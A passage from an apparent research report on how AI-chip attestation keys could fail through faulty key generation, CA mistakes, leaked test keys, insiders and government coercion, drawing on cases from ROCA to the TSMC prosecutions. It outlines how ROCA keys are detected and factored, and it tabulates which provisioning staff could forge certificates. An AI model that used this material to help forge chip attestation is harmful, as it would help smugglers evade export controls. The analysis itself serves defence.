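Cloudflare, a US company that runs internet infrastructure, operates a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that helps millions of devices find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for this address without permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its production system. It told Cloudflare that the secret keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare had no way to verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

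All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but the first public discussion of them, on 1 September 2025, came more than 18 months after the first was issued. Zhang (2025) alerted Mozilla's security mailing list in *Incident Report* on 3 September, when three of the certificates were still valid.

Cloudflare had less excuse than most for missing the certificates, because it runs both a log and a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates. Cloudflare said its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Even if they had, it said, it manages too many names for staff to keep up with manual reviews, and it had not built good enough filters. It also said it had not switched on alerts for all of its own domains because of the false alarms. Two people reported the problem through Cloudflare's official channel for security flaws, but staff mishandled both reports.

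Fina seems to have noticed at least some of its mistakes, since it had revoked nine of the twelve certificates before the public reports, including five within 35 minutes of issuing them. Yet it repeated the same error for a year and a half, and the revocations did not prompt anyone outside Fina to ask what was going wrong.

Cloudflare was also lucky that Fina logged the certificates. Most programs that would connect to 1.1.1.1 this way don't require a log timestamp, so they would have accepted an unlogged certificate from any CA they trusted. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not.

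### The eMudhra keys and other trouble in 2026

The most serious known case of 2026 concerns eMudhra, an Indian CA. In October a researcher named Wayne reported that anyone could recover eight of its issuing keys from the public certificates alone. He proved it by signing the message "We have a problem here" with all eight. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, attributes the flaw to how eMudhra generated the keys and dates it to the creation of the certificates in April 2025.

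For about 18 months, anyone who found the flaw could have impersonated any website to software that trusted eMudhra and did not check the logs. However carefully eMudhra guarded the keys, an attacker could compute them without access to its systems. A chip vendor would face the same risk if it generated an issuing key badly.

Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on 17 October, the day Wayne reported them to the browser makers. Apple followed on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. *Browsers Block eMudhra Intermediate CAs Over Recoverable Private Keys* (Arghire, 2026) also reported the blocks. Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026) reported that eMudhra decided to leave the global market for website certificates. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the official incident record, was still open on 10 November.

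The case is good evidence that Certificate Transparency protects browser users. The logs contained no certificates signed with the eight keys during those 18 months, and browsers that require log timestamps would have rejected an unlogged forgery. Much other software doesn't check the logs, so the lack of entries doesn't show whether anyone attacked it.

Also in October, Google reported that hackers had obtained counterfeit certificates for major online services after hijacking three country-code domains, the country-specific endings such as .nl (Fadilpašić (2026), in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers*). CAs normally check that an applicant controls a domain before certifying it. Someone who takes over a country's domain can pass that check, so the CAs may have followed their rules and still signed false certificates. A false entry in a chip registry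 would have much the same effect.

### Where chips differ from websites

To use a false website certificate, an attacker also has to intercept the connection between the victim and the real website, as Cloudflare points out. A smuggler with a false chip certificate doesn't need to do this, because the verifier is already connected to the smuggler's computer.

False chip certificates could also be harder for outsiders to notice. Google recognised Symantec's certificate as false because it knew it hadn't asked for one. An invented chip has no owner to complain, so somebody would have to check chip certificates against production records, much as DigiNotar's daily test compared certificates with orders.

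The chip vendor has an easier job in one respect, because a verifier of Nvidia's GPUs needs to trust only Nvidia's root and the authorities below it. Browsers trust many CAs, and each can generally certify any website, so Cloudflare was exposed to mistakes by a Croatian company it had no dealings with.

The biggest difference is what happens after a CA loses its customers' trust. Browser makers can threaten to remove a CA because websites can switch to another one. In July 2017, the browser makers agreed on a plan to phase out Symantec, and Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a timetable for the transition. DigiCert (2017) took over issuing Symantec's certificates on 1 December and offered customers free replacements. Customers could also choose any other CA that Chrome trusted, according to eWeek's *Google Sets Deadline to Replace Symantec Website Certificates*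 (2017).

Chrome first stopped trusting certificates that Symantec had issued before 1 June 2016, the date from which Google required Symantec to log every new certificate. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes these older certificates as the most at risk. Chrome stopped trusting the rest in the autumn of 2018, more than a year after the agreement. Browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, but Symantec had far more customers, and cutting them all off at once would have disrupted much of the web.

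A website operator can generate a new key pair and prove control of the domain to another CA, often within minutes, but the owner of an installed GPU has no equivalent option. Another organisation could in principle certify the GPU's existing public key after establishing that the GPU was genuine, but the best evidence of that is usually the vendor's certificate or production records.

Chip attestation also has no obvious counterpart to the browser makers. Browser makers don't own most of the CAs they supervise, whereas a chip vendor may run the root, the issuing system and the status server itself. A regulator could refuse to accept the vendor's attestations, but it would then be unable to check any of that vendor's chips remotely, including those whose attestations were genuine.

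The Dutch tax administration faced a small version of this choice in 2011. Most of DigiNotar's remaining public certificates became invalid on 1 November, but the ones used for tax filings stayed valid. The tax administration added other security measures and accepted the remaining risk. Two of DigiNotar's systems were too important to tax and customs to switch off, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not examine them. A regulator that depended on attestations from a million installed chips would probably face similar pressure to keep accepting them.

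## What happens when manufacturers make or handle device keys badly?

A manufacturer's own mistakes can compromise its keys, even without a spy or a thief. A chipmaker's shortcut once let outsiders compute the secret keys of millions of devices. The supplier of Estonia's identity cards made keys on the wrong machine, PC makers shipped a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and factory-installed keys for Android phones ended up on the internet. An AI chip maker could make most of the same mistakes, although none of these products was an AI chip.

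### ROCA, a shortcut for finding primes

RSA is an older form of public-key cryptography that many devices still use. To make an RSA key pair, a device chooses two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *N* = *pq*, the main part of the public key. Anyone who can split *N* back into *p* and *q* can compute the secret key. Splitting *N* is infeasible if the primes are long enough and the device chose them at random.

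Finding primes is slow work for a small chip, which has to test many candidates. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by an Estonian security company, explains that smart card makers therefore use shortcuts. The German chipmaker Infineon built every prime from this formula:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*).

*M* is the product of the smallest primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on, up to 701 for a 2048-bit key), and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. The formula saves time because it never produces a number divisible by any of those primes. But *M* is public and the same for every key of a given length, so only *k* and *a* are secret.

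In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues worked out this formula by studying large numbers of keys from Infineon's cards, without seeing the company's code. The flaw became known as ROCA, after the title of their paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*.

A small example shows how the weak keys can be recognised. Let *M* be 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A large prime chosen at random can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12 (17, 79, 83, 151 and so on). A prime built from the formula must leave one of those 12, and so must the product of two such primes. An outsider can therefore test a public key by dividing it by 210 and checking whether the remainder is one of the 12. An ordinary key would match by chance a quarter of the time, but with the real *M* for a 512-bit key the chance falls to about 1 in 2^154. The researchers' version of this test takes microseconds.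 It identified all of 3 million weak keys and wrongly flagged none of a million ordinary ones.

The formula also made it possible to find the primes. A technique by the cryptographer Don Coppersmith can recover a whole prime from about half of its bits, and guessing *a* correctly gives more than enough. The full *M* leaves far too many values of *a* to try, roughly 2^255 for a 2048-bit key, so the researchers dropped some of the factors of *M*. In the small example, dropping the 7 leaves *M* = 30 and four possible remainders instead of 12. For a 2048-bit key, dropping factors cut the number of guesses to about 21 billion, each taking a fifth of a second to test.

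Nemec and colleagues estimated the worst-case cost of breaking one key. The average cost would be half as much.

| Key length | Time on one processor core (2017 estimate) | Cost of renting computers from Amazon (2017 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.84 × 10^25 years | $8.13 × 10^27 |
| 4096 bits | 1.28 × 10^9 years | $3.66 × 10^11 |

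A 3072-bit key was harder to break than a 4096-bit one. Infineon used the same *M* for every key length from 1984 to 3936 bits, so the formula fixed a smaller share of each prime in a 3072-bit key than in a 4096-bit key.

These historical figures were already too high within days of the paper's release. Goodin (2017) reported in *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had devised a 25% more efficient attack. They thought graphics cards might reduce the average cost of breaking a 2048-bit key to $2,000 in electricity. Breaking an old Infineon key today probably costs much less than the table suggests.

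The fault was in the code that turned random numbers into primes. The random number generator in these chips worked properly, so testing its output would not have revealed the fault. Official evaluation didn't catch it either, although the library was in products with two well-known security certifications. Infineon supplied the library to developers only as compiled code. CRoCS's *Vulnerable RSA generation CVE-2017-15361*, the researchers' disclosure page, dates the earliest affected chips to 2012, so the flaw went unreported for about five years.

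The flaw also affected attestation. Nemec and colleagues examined 41 laptop models with a trusted platform module (TPM), the kind of security chip that Nvidia also puts in its switch trays, and found that about 24% of the models produced weak keys. A TPM's endorsement key is permanent, and someone who computed it could pass off a key made on another computer as the TPM's own. The researchers noted that the chip alone is almost impossible to replace, so an organisation would have to replace the whole laptop.

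### Estonia suspends its identity cards

Estonians use the chip in their identity cards to log in to public services, sign contracts and vote online. Gemalto, whose SIM card business GCHQ had targeted, supplied the cards. From October 2014 they contained the faulty Infineon chip, and about 750,000 cards were vulnerable.

The researchers told Estonia's Information System Authority about the flaw on 30 August 2017. According to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*, the Police and Border Guard Board, which issues the cards, asked Gemalto about it on 4 September and got confirmation the next day. The board later sued for about €300,000, arguing that Gemalto should have warned it without being asked. The state depended on Gemalto, its supplier, to pass on warnings from the company that had made the mistake.

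Estonia told the public in early September but did not suspend the certificates until 3 November, 65 days after the warning. Goodin notes that it kept issuing vulnerable cards until 25 October. Officials at first described an attack as complicated and expensive. The prime minister justified the suspension by saying that the flaw had turned out to affect cards and computers around the world, which had drawn the attention of international cybercrime networks.

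Cybernetica estimated that replacing all the cards would have taken at least a year. Estonia repaired them over the internet instead. The University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022) describes how the update replaced part of the card's firmware, and how the card then generated a new key pair and asked the CA to certify it. The new keys used elliptic curves, a different kind of cryptography that doesn't need large secret primes. Cardholders had until 31 March 2018 to update.

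Whether an AI chip could recover in the same way would depend on where the fault was. If the secret in the fuses was good but replaceable firmware computed a weak key from it, new firmware could compute a strong key from the same secret. The vendor would still need a way to recognise the genuine chip, as it would after a theft. Estonia's cards held separate secrets for managing them after issue, which probably served this purpose. No update would help if the fault was in permanent start-up code or if the fused secret was predictable.

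### Keys made on the wrong machine

Estonia's contract with Gemalto required each card to generate its own keys and never release the private ones. In February 2017, before anyone in Estonia had heard of ROCA, the University of Tartu researcher Arnis Parsovs told the Information System Authority that some cards did not meet this requirement.

*Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) examined the public keys in certificates collected from the public directory of cardholders. In several cases, different people's cards had the same key, so these people could have impersonated each other. Some certificates contained a damaged RSA modulus *N*. A damaged *N* is usually no longer the product of two large primes, so it may be easy to factor. In one case, this allowed a secret key to be fully recovered.

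Two cards that choose long random primes will almost never choose the same ones. The duplicates could have come from cards with very poor random number generators, but a simpler explanation was that another machine had made one key and written it to both cards.

Duplicates could expose only a few cards, so investigators looked for the rest using small differences in how RSA programs choose primes. Suppose a card always sets the first two bits of each 1024-bit prime to 1. Each prime is then at least three quarters of 2^1024, so *N* is at least nine sixteenths of 2^2048, and its first byte is at least 144. A key whose first byte is 130 therefore cannot have come from that card. Because either the card or another program could have produced a first byte of 200, investigators have to compare the distribution of first bytes across many keys. Matyas (2023), in a lecture on what RSA public keys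 reveal, uses the leading bits of the Estonian keys as an example of keys "not generated on chip".

According to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, the authority did not take Parsovs at his word. It eventually asked Cybernetica to check, and the company, working with University of Tartu researchers, concluded that another machine had generated the keys of 74,581 cards. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica called the chance that the cards had made these keys themselves "microscopic". Another public hint had come in the meantime from the ROCA study by Nemec and colleagues, which noted "a mix of on-card and out-of-card key generation" in a sample of Estonian certificates about half a year before the state announced the breach in May 2018.

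ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, a notice on the state's identity card website, says that the affected cards had been renewed at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017. Cards renewed from a home computer were not affected. According to Postimees, Gemalto had set up the machines in the police offices to generate keys outside the chip, and a police audit found that the agency did not know this. Postimees also reports that the practice stopped after 2014, which doesn't match the state's dates. The newspaper may have confused the year the affected cards stopped being issued with the year the faulty renewals ended.

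Ansper guessed that Gemalto wanted to save time. A card could take minutes or much longer to generate its keys, while people waited at the counter. An AI chip maker has a similar incentive, because every extra second on a test machine costs money.

The state revoked the certificates of the roughly 12,500 affected cards that were still valid, although it knew of no misuse. Whoever had generated a key outside the chip could have used it without the card or its PIN. When Postimees asked whether anyone had kept copies, Ansper said finding out would take a very thorough investigation and he didn't know whether it was possible.

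In September 2018 the police sued Gemalto for €152 million. ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* quotes the agency's deputy head as saying Cybernetica's analysis showed the breach could have happened only with Gemalto's knowledge and deliberate action. Gemalto (2018) replied that it had not breached its obligations and that the claim was "totally out of proportion" to what the police had offered during settlement talks. Gemalto settled in 2021 by paying €2.2 million, about 1.4% of the claim, but the settlement didn't resolve the factual dispute. The statistical evidence that the keys were generated outside the cards is strong, but it can't show who decided to do this or why.

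The breach shut the company out of Estonia only temporarily. Thales bought Gemalto in 2019, and by 2026 Thales was supplying the country's new identity cards under an eight-year contract, according to its announcement *Estonia Raises the Bar for Secure Digital Identity in Europe*.

### Why an outsider could catch the breach

Parsovs could check whether Gemalto had made the keys as its contract specified, without access to its machines, its staff or anyone's secret key. The method used to make each key left traces in the public half, and Estonia published the public keys.

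The official checks did worse. Parsovs told the journalist Harrik that security audits had missed the practice for all five years it went on. Margus Arm of the Information System Authority responded that audits only check whether a process meets its requirements, so they can't reveal a problem if the requirements are faulty. That is true in general but a weak defence here, because the requirement was sound and Gemalto's machines violated it.

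Publishing the keys also made weak ones easier for attackers to collect, so Estonia temporarily closed its certificate directory during the ROCA crisis. Closing it didn't make the keys any stronger, and it kept out researchers who might have found other problems. An AI chip vendor that published its device certificates would face the same dilemma if it discovered a flaw like ROCA.

Parsovs's methods would only partly work on newer chips. An elliptic-curve secret key is a random number within a fixed range, so any two programs that choose it properly produce public keys with the same distribution. Estonia's police could renew a card today with an elliptic-curve key made on an office computer, and the public key would contain no sign of it. Duplicates would still show up if the people making the keys used one twice. For AI chips with elliptic-curve keys, published certificates could therefore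 expose key injection only when it was done carelessly.

### A test key in hundreds of computer models

Most PCs use Secure Boot to check the signatures on software that runs before the operating system. Its top-level key, the Platform Key, controls who may change the computer's list of approved signers. The PC maker should create this key pair, keep the secret half safe, and put only the public half in its computers.

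AMI, which supplies start-up firmware to many PC makers, included a test Platform Key that its customers were supposed to replace, but many never did. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, recalls finding the words "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK" in the Platform Keys of some shipped devices. It soon discovered that the secret half of one of these keys had leaked. Binarly dates the leak to 2023, while TechSpot reports that the key was on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2022.

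Binarly named the problem PKfail and published its findings in July 2024. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reports 813 affected products. Binarly also let people upload firmware for checking. Of 10,095 uploads, 791 (about 8%) contained an untrusted key, according to the researchers' conference slides, LABScon's *PKfail* (2024). People with a reason to worry were probably more likely to upload, so the share among all PCs could be quite different. The researchers also found four test keys in the uploads that they hadn't seen before, including one from the server maker Supermicro.

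Unlike a device key, a Platform Key determines which software a computer will accept, and thousands of computers can safely contain the same public half. Someone with the secret half could approve malicious start-up software on all of them but couldn't use it to prove that a laptop was a particular machine. The remedy also differs, because the public half is in rewritable memory and can be replaced. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, advised owners to install updated firmware and pointed them to a tool that replaces the test keys. Binarly contrasts the Platform Key with Boot Guard, an earlier check in the start-up process, which relies on a fingerprint of the key information that is fused into the hardware and can't easily be changed.

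Still, the mistake could easily happen with device keys. Factories need dummy secrets and certificates to test a provisioning line before production. If the line later skipped the step that writes a real secret, all the chips would share the same one, and anyone with the test files could know it. As with PKfail, nobody would have to act maliciously, and the chips would appear to work normally.

### Android keys that leaked from the factory system

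Android phones also use attestation, mainly so apps and online services can check that a phone is genuine and unmodified. Google originally had phone makers inject the attestation keys at the factory. Google wanted many phones to share each key so that apps couldn't use the keys to track people. Its compatibility rules suggest one key for every 100,000 phones of a model.

With this design, the chips can't generate the key themselves, because 100,000 chips can't independently produce the same random secret. Someone has to create the key outside the phone and distribute it, usually in a file called a keybox that also contains the certificates. Leaked keyboxes now circulate online. Some may have come from manufacturers or their suppliers and others from phones with security flaws, but it is often hard to tell which.

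Sharing a key between phones makes a leak hard to trace. If each chip has its own key, a leaked copy identifies the chip, and production records may show which site provisioned it and on what day. A leaked batch key only narrows the search to 100,000 phones and everyone who handled the file. Because phones share keys, Google also has to weigh each revocation against the number of honest owners it would cut off.

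As of 2026, Android is partway through replacing factory-installed keys with a newer system of short-lived certificates, but many older phones still rely on the factory keys. When Google moved to a new root certificate in the spring, phones on the newer system could fetch new certificates. Older phones can't, so a service that wants to accept them presumably has to keep trusting the old root and checking Google's revocation list. A stricter service could refuse all factory-installed keys, but it would also turn away legitimate users with older phones.

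### What on-chip generation can and can't fix

| Failure | Where it happened | Would on-chip generation prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the device could keep a copy of its secret | Estonian renewals, older Android phones | Yes, if no outside machine can read the secret while the chip makes it |
| Two devices have the same secret by mistake | Estonian cards | Yes, unless their random number generators are very poor |
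| A whole batch shares one secret by design | Older Android phones | Yes, but the vendor then needs another way to protect owners from tracking, if that matters |
| The device makes keys that outsiders can compute | ROCA | No |
| A certificate contains a damaged public key | Estonian cards | No, because the damage can happen after the chip sends out a good key |
| A test key stays in the finished product | PKfail | Not for keys that approve software. It would help with device secrets if the factory always runs the generation step |

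ROCA is the most awkward case for on-chip key generation because the chips generated their own keys, as intended, and the keys were still weak. Generating keys on the chip prevents people from copying them in transit, but it makes every chip depend on the same code. About ten times as many Estonian cards had ROCA keys as had keys generated outside the chip. An engineer who wanted to weaken a vendor's keys could try to introduce a similar flaw, and investigators might find it hard to distinguish from an honest attempt to save time.

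The more basic problem with the Estonian renewals is that the state had chosen on-chip key generation but didn't get it. A buyer of AI chips who reads that each chip makes its own key is in a similar position. The statement may accurately describe the design, but the buyer also needs evidence that the provisioning line follows it.

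## How could an employee or a whole company be corrupted or coerced?

Even a well-designed provisioning line depends on the people who run it and on the managers who can change the rules.

### Who has useful access

The table lists the jobs that matter most. Nvidia has not published who does these jobs for its GPUs or what those people can access, so the list is inferred from the open designs and from the failures of certificate authorities.

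| Role | Secrets the person might be able to copy | What the person could do without copying a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Key-system administrator | Key databases, backups and any master secret stored outside an HSM | Give an account permission to request signatures, or switch off a check |
| Certificate operator | Usually none, because the issuing key stays in the HSM | Submit or approve a request for a chip that doesn't exist |
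| Test engineer | Injected secrets that reach the test machine unencrypted, or a chip's own secret if a test path stays open | Pass off a laptop's public key as a chip's, if the check on requests is weak |
| Firmware signer | The firmware signing key, if it is outside an HSM | Approve firmware that leaks a secret or reports false measurements |
| Registry staff | Usually none, because a registry needs only public keys | Add a false chip, or replace a real chip's public key |
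| Supplier's staff | Whatever passes through the equipment they maintain | Change software that everyone else on the line relies on |
| Executive | Usually none directly | Order staff to keep copies, grant someone access, or delay the announcement of a theft |

The difference between the last two columns matters to anyone trying to recruit an insider. An insider who copies a secret has to help only once, while one who requests false certificates has to keep the job and could get caught or have second thoughts with every request.

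A technician at a test station may be able to copy more secrets than the chief executive, but an executive can make a bad practice company policy. If a manager told staff to keep a copy of every device secret in case of repairs, most would probably see nothing odd in it. RSA kept its customers' seeds for much the same reason.

### Why insiders help

Bribery has worked on a large scale where staff could approve something valuable. According to the US Justice Department, a fraudster bribed call-centre workers at the phone company AT&T from 2012 to unlock phones tied to its network. The scheme unlocked about 1.9 million phones, and one worker received $428,500 over five years. At first the workers used their own logins. When AT&T made this harder, they installed malware for him. Like these workers, a corrupt certificate operator wouldn't need to steal a secret.

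Insiders have apparently stolen a master key too. South Africa's Sunday Times reported in 2020 that someone had printed the master key of Postbank, a state-owned bank, at an old data centre in Pretoria. The bank suspected its own employees. The thieves took about 56 million rand from customers, and the bank expected to spend more than a billion rand replacing some 12 million cards. This is probably the closest known parallel to an insider stealing a chip vendor's master derivation secret.

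Chip smugglers could afford large bribes. The Next Web (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, in March with conspiring to smuggle roughly $2.5 billion of Nvidia-equipped servers to China. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court set the trial for November. The alleged methods included using heat guns to swap serial number labels and showing dummy servers to auditors. A bribe of one-thousandth of the servers' value would be $2.5 million, a tempting sum for a test engineer. Smugglers can't move a device key with a heat gun, so if regulators come to rely on attestation, smugglers will have more reason to look for an accomplice in provisioning.

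Some insiders aren't motivated by money. Edward Snowden copied NSA documents out of conviction, so an employer that watched only for debts and unexplained spending would have had little to notice. Grievance can lead to sabotage instead of theft. In 2025 a US court sentenced a software developer to four years in prison for planting code that locked thousands of colleagues out of their employer's network when the company disabled his account. An embittered registry employee could delete the entries for genuine chips, causing those chips to fail attestation.

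An insider can also help without knowing it, like the Gemalto employees whose accounts GCHQ targeted. Threats are harder to guard against, because an honest and careful employee may still give in. In Belfast in 2004, robbers held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage and made the officials help them take £26.5 million from the vault. Requiring two people to act together would not have stopped a gang that could coerce both.

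### The TSMC prosecutions

The best-documented recent insider case at a chipmaker concerns TSMC, Nvidia's main foundry. Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells manufacturing equipment to TSMC. He wanted to know how etching machines performed in TSMC's new 2-nanometre process, so that his new employer could win more orders.

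Chen Li-ming got the material from former colleagues. According to a 2026 report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑*, from August 2023 he had Wu Ping-chun, Ko Yi-ping and others open internal files on their work laptops while he photographed the screens with his phone. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database, so between May 2024 and June 2025 he logged in with the account and password of a colleague who didn't know about the leak. He photographed confidential material and sent it to Chen Li-ming.

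TSMC noticed "abnormal access" to confidential files and filed a complaint on 8 July 2025 (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*). That was about 23 months after the photographing began. The company had strong reasons to protect these files and was monitoring access to them, so the delay suggests that monitoring may not catch a key thief quickly.

In April 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Bruyas reports that Wu and Ko got shorter terms because they had confessed and TSMC had forgiven them in writing. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that the Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, so all four sentences are final. Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee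 whom the court convicted of destroying evidence, was still appealing then.

The court also convicted Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the first company found guilty under the amended National Security Act. Taipei Times (2026) reports that prosecutors accused the company of failing to supervise Chen Li-ming, and that investigators found TSMC secrets still in its cloud storage. The court suspended a fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) on condition that the company pay the same amount in total to TSMC and the treasury. Tokyo Electron denied that it or Tokyo Electron Taiwan was involved as an organisation, and TSMC told the court that the secrets had not spread beyond those two companies.

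The judge said that Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance", according to the US radio station WOKV. Nothing published about the case suggests that a foreign government recruited him. It was enough that he had old friends at TSMC and a sales job that depended on knowing what they knew.

Prosecutors do allege a Chinese connection in a separate case. In July 2026 they indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). They say the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network linked to the Chinese military.

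Both cases are about manufacturing secrets. They show that people at a foundry can have access to valuable information and a reason to pass it on, but not that anyone has stolen a device key. The engineers worked on making chips, and the people who provision keys may work for a different company.

These methods could only partly carry over to key provisioning. A 256-bit master secret is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so a single photograph of a screen could capture it. Photographing a database of one million device secrets would take 20,000 pictures at 50 secrets per screen, and a phone camera can't capture a key that an HSM never displays. The borrowed password is perhaps more worrying. As at Comodo, a login would be enough to request false certificates, and if it belonged to a colleague, the log would identify the wrong person.

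### Crypto AG, a vendor that spies owned

Ordinary checks on employees rely on the company itself being honest. Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported, largely from an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million. The German service sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

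The owners had some machines designed so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. This type of cipher machine mixes each message with a long stream of characters that should be unpredictable. A weakened machine could produce a stream that looked random but had a pattern the codebreakers could exploit. Customers' messages would then be readable even if they chose their own keys and kept them secret. The equivalent in an AI chip would be a random number generator whose output the designer could predict.

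Very few employees had to know about the operation. Most engineers and salespeople believed the machines were good, and competent staff could disrupt the operation by fixing the weaknesses. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after he apparently fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines on his own initiative and American codebreakers found they could no longer read Syrian messages. Background checks would have been useless because the owners were part of the operation and the employees who threatened it were honest.

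Suspicions about Crypto AG circulated for decades, and the Baltimore Sun published a detailed account in 1995, yet many governments kept buying from it. The Soviet Union and China never became customers. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company.

Nobody has produced evidence that an AI chip vendor is under similar control. Hiding the ownership of a listed company such as Nvidia would be much harder than hiding that of a small private firm. But an agency might not need to own a vendor if it could recruit the few people who design the key generator, or if the law let it demand their help.

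### What governments can legally demand

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, amended in 2018, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for the help they need, and Article 10 covers intelligence work inside and outside China. Someone who obstructs the agencies can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

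Article 8 of the law requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. But these articles don't require a court to approve a request, and they give a company no procedure for contesting one before it complies. They also don't mention cryptographic keys, so whether an agency could use them to get a chip's secret from a factory is open to interpretation. A manager in China would still take a considerable risk by refusing.

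US law limits more tightly who can make a demand and for what purpose, but some of its provisions are also broad. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a judge who approves surveillance of a suspected foreign agent can order a phone company, landlord, custodian or "other specified person" to provide "all information, facilities, or technical assistance necessary". The recipient must keep the surveillance secret. Section 702 of the act, in its 2024 version, lets officials direct communications providers to help target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. It covers many firms with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. These could include a chip vendor's cloud business, though its factories are less clearly covered.

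Courts can also use the All Writs Act of 1789, which allows orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In 2016 a judge in California used it to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple refused. The FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided whether a company can be made to write and sign weakened software.

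Lavabit, a small email company, is probably the closest US precedent for a demand for keys. In 2013 a court ordered it to hand over the secret key that protected all its customers' connections, although the FBI was investigating only one customer. Lavabit's owner first supplied the key as pages of tiny print. The court imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. He did so, then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government had been entitled to the key.

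Unlike under the Chinese law, a company can fight a US order in court, as Apple did publicly, though this helps a customer abroad less when the proceedings are secret. Which law matters more also depends on the verifier. A US regulator checking exported chips has little reason to fear a US order to Nvidia, but might worry about a supplier in China. A foreign government using attestation to protect its data on Nvidia hardware is more likely to worry about the US order.

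### China's allegation about the H20

China has already expressed that concern, though not about device keys. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

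Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog in August 2025 that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, was also sceptical because the announcement gave so little detail, according to a news report quoted in the comments on Schneier's post.

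The regulator published no technical evidence, so there is little reason to believe the specific claim. But Nvidia can't easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function, and it would find it even harder to prove that nobody kept a copy of the chip's key, so a Chinese buyer has to decide whether to trust Nvidia on both points.

### The inquiries into Nvidia's chief executive

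*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his contacts with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) identifies her as Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips.

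CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang* reported that Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe company secrets or national security had been compromised. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, a little over a week after he resigned. Nvidia announced that the board had taken advice from senior US government officials and was confident his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating the reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. President Trump said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

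On 3 December, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had "never provided sensitive or confidential information" to Alice Huang. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that he had not believed she was a spy and that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing about her. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that House investigators had questioned him privately for more than 11 hours two days earlier, and that senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing board members.

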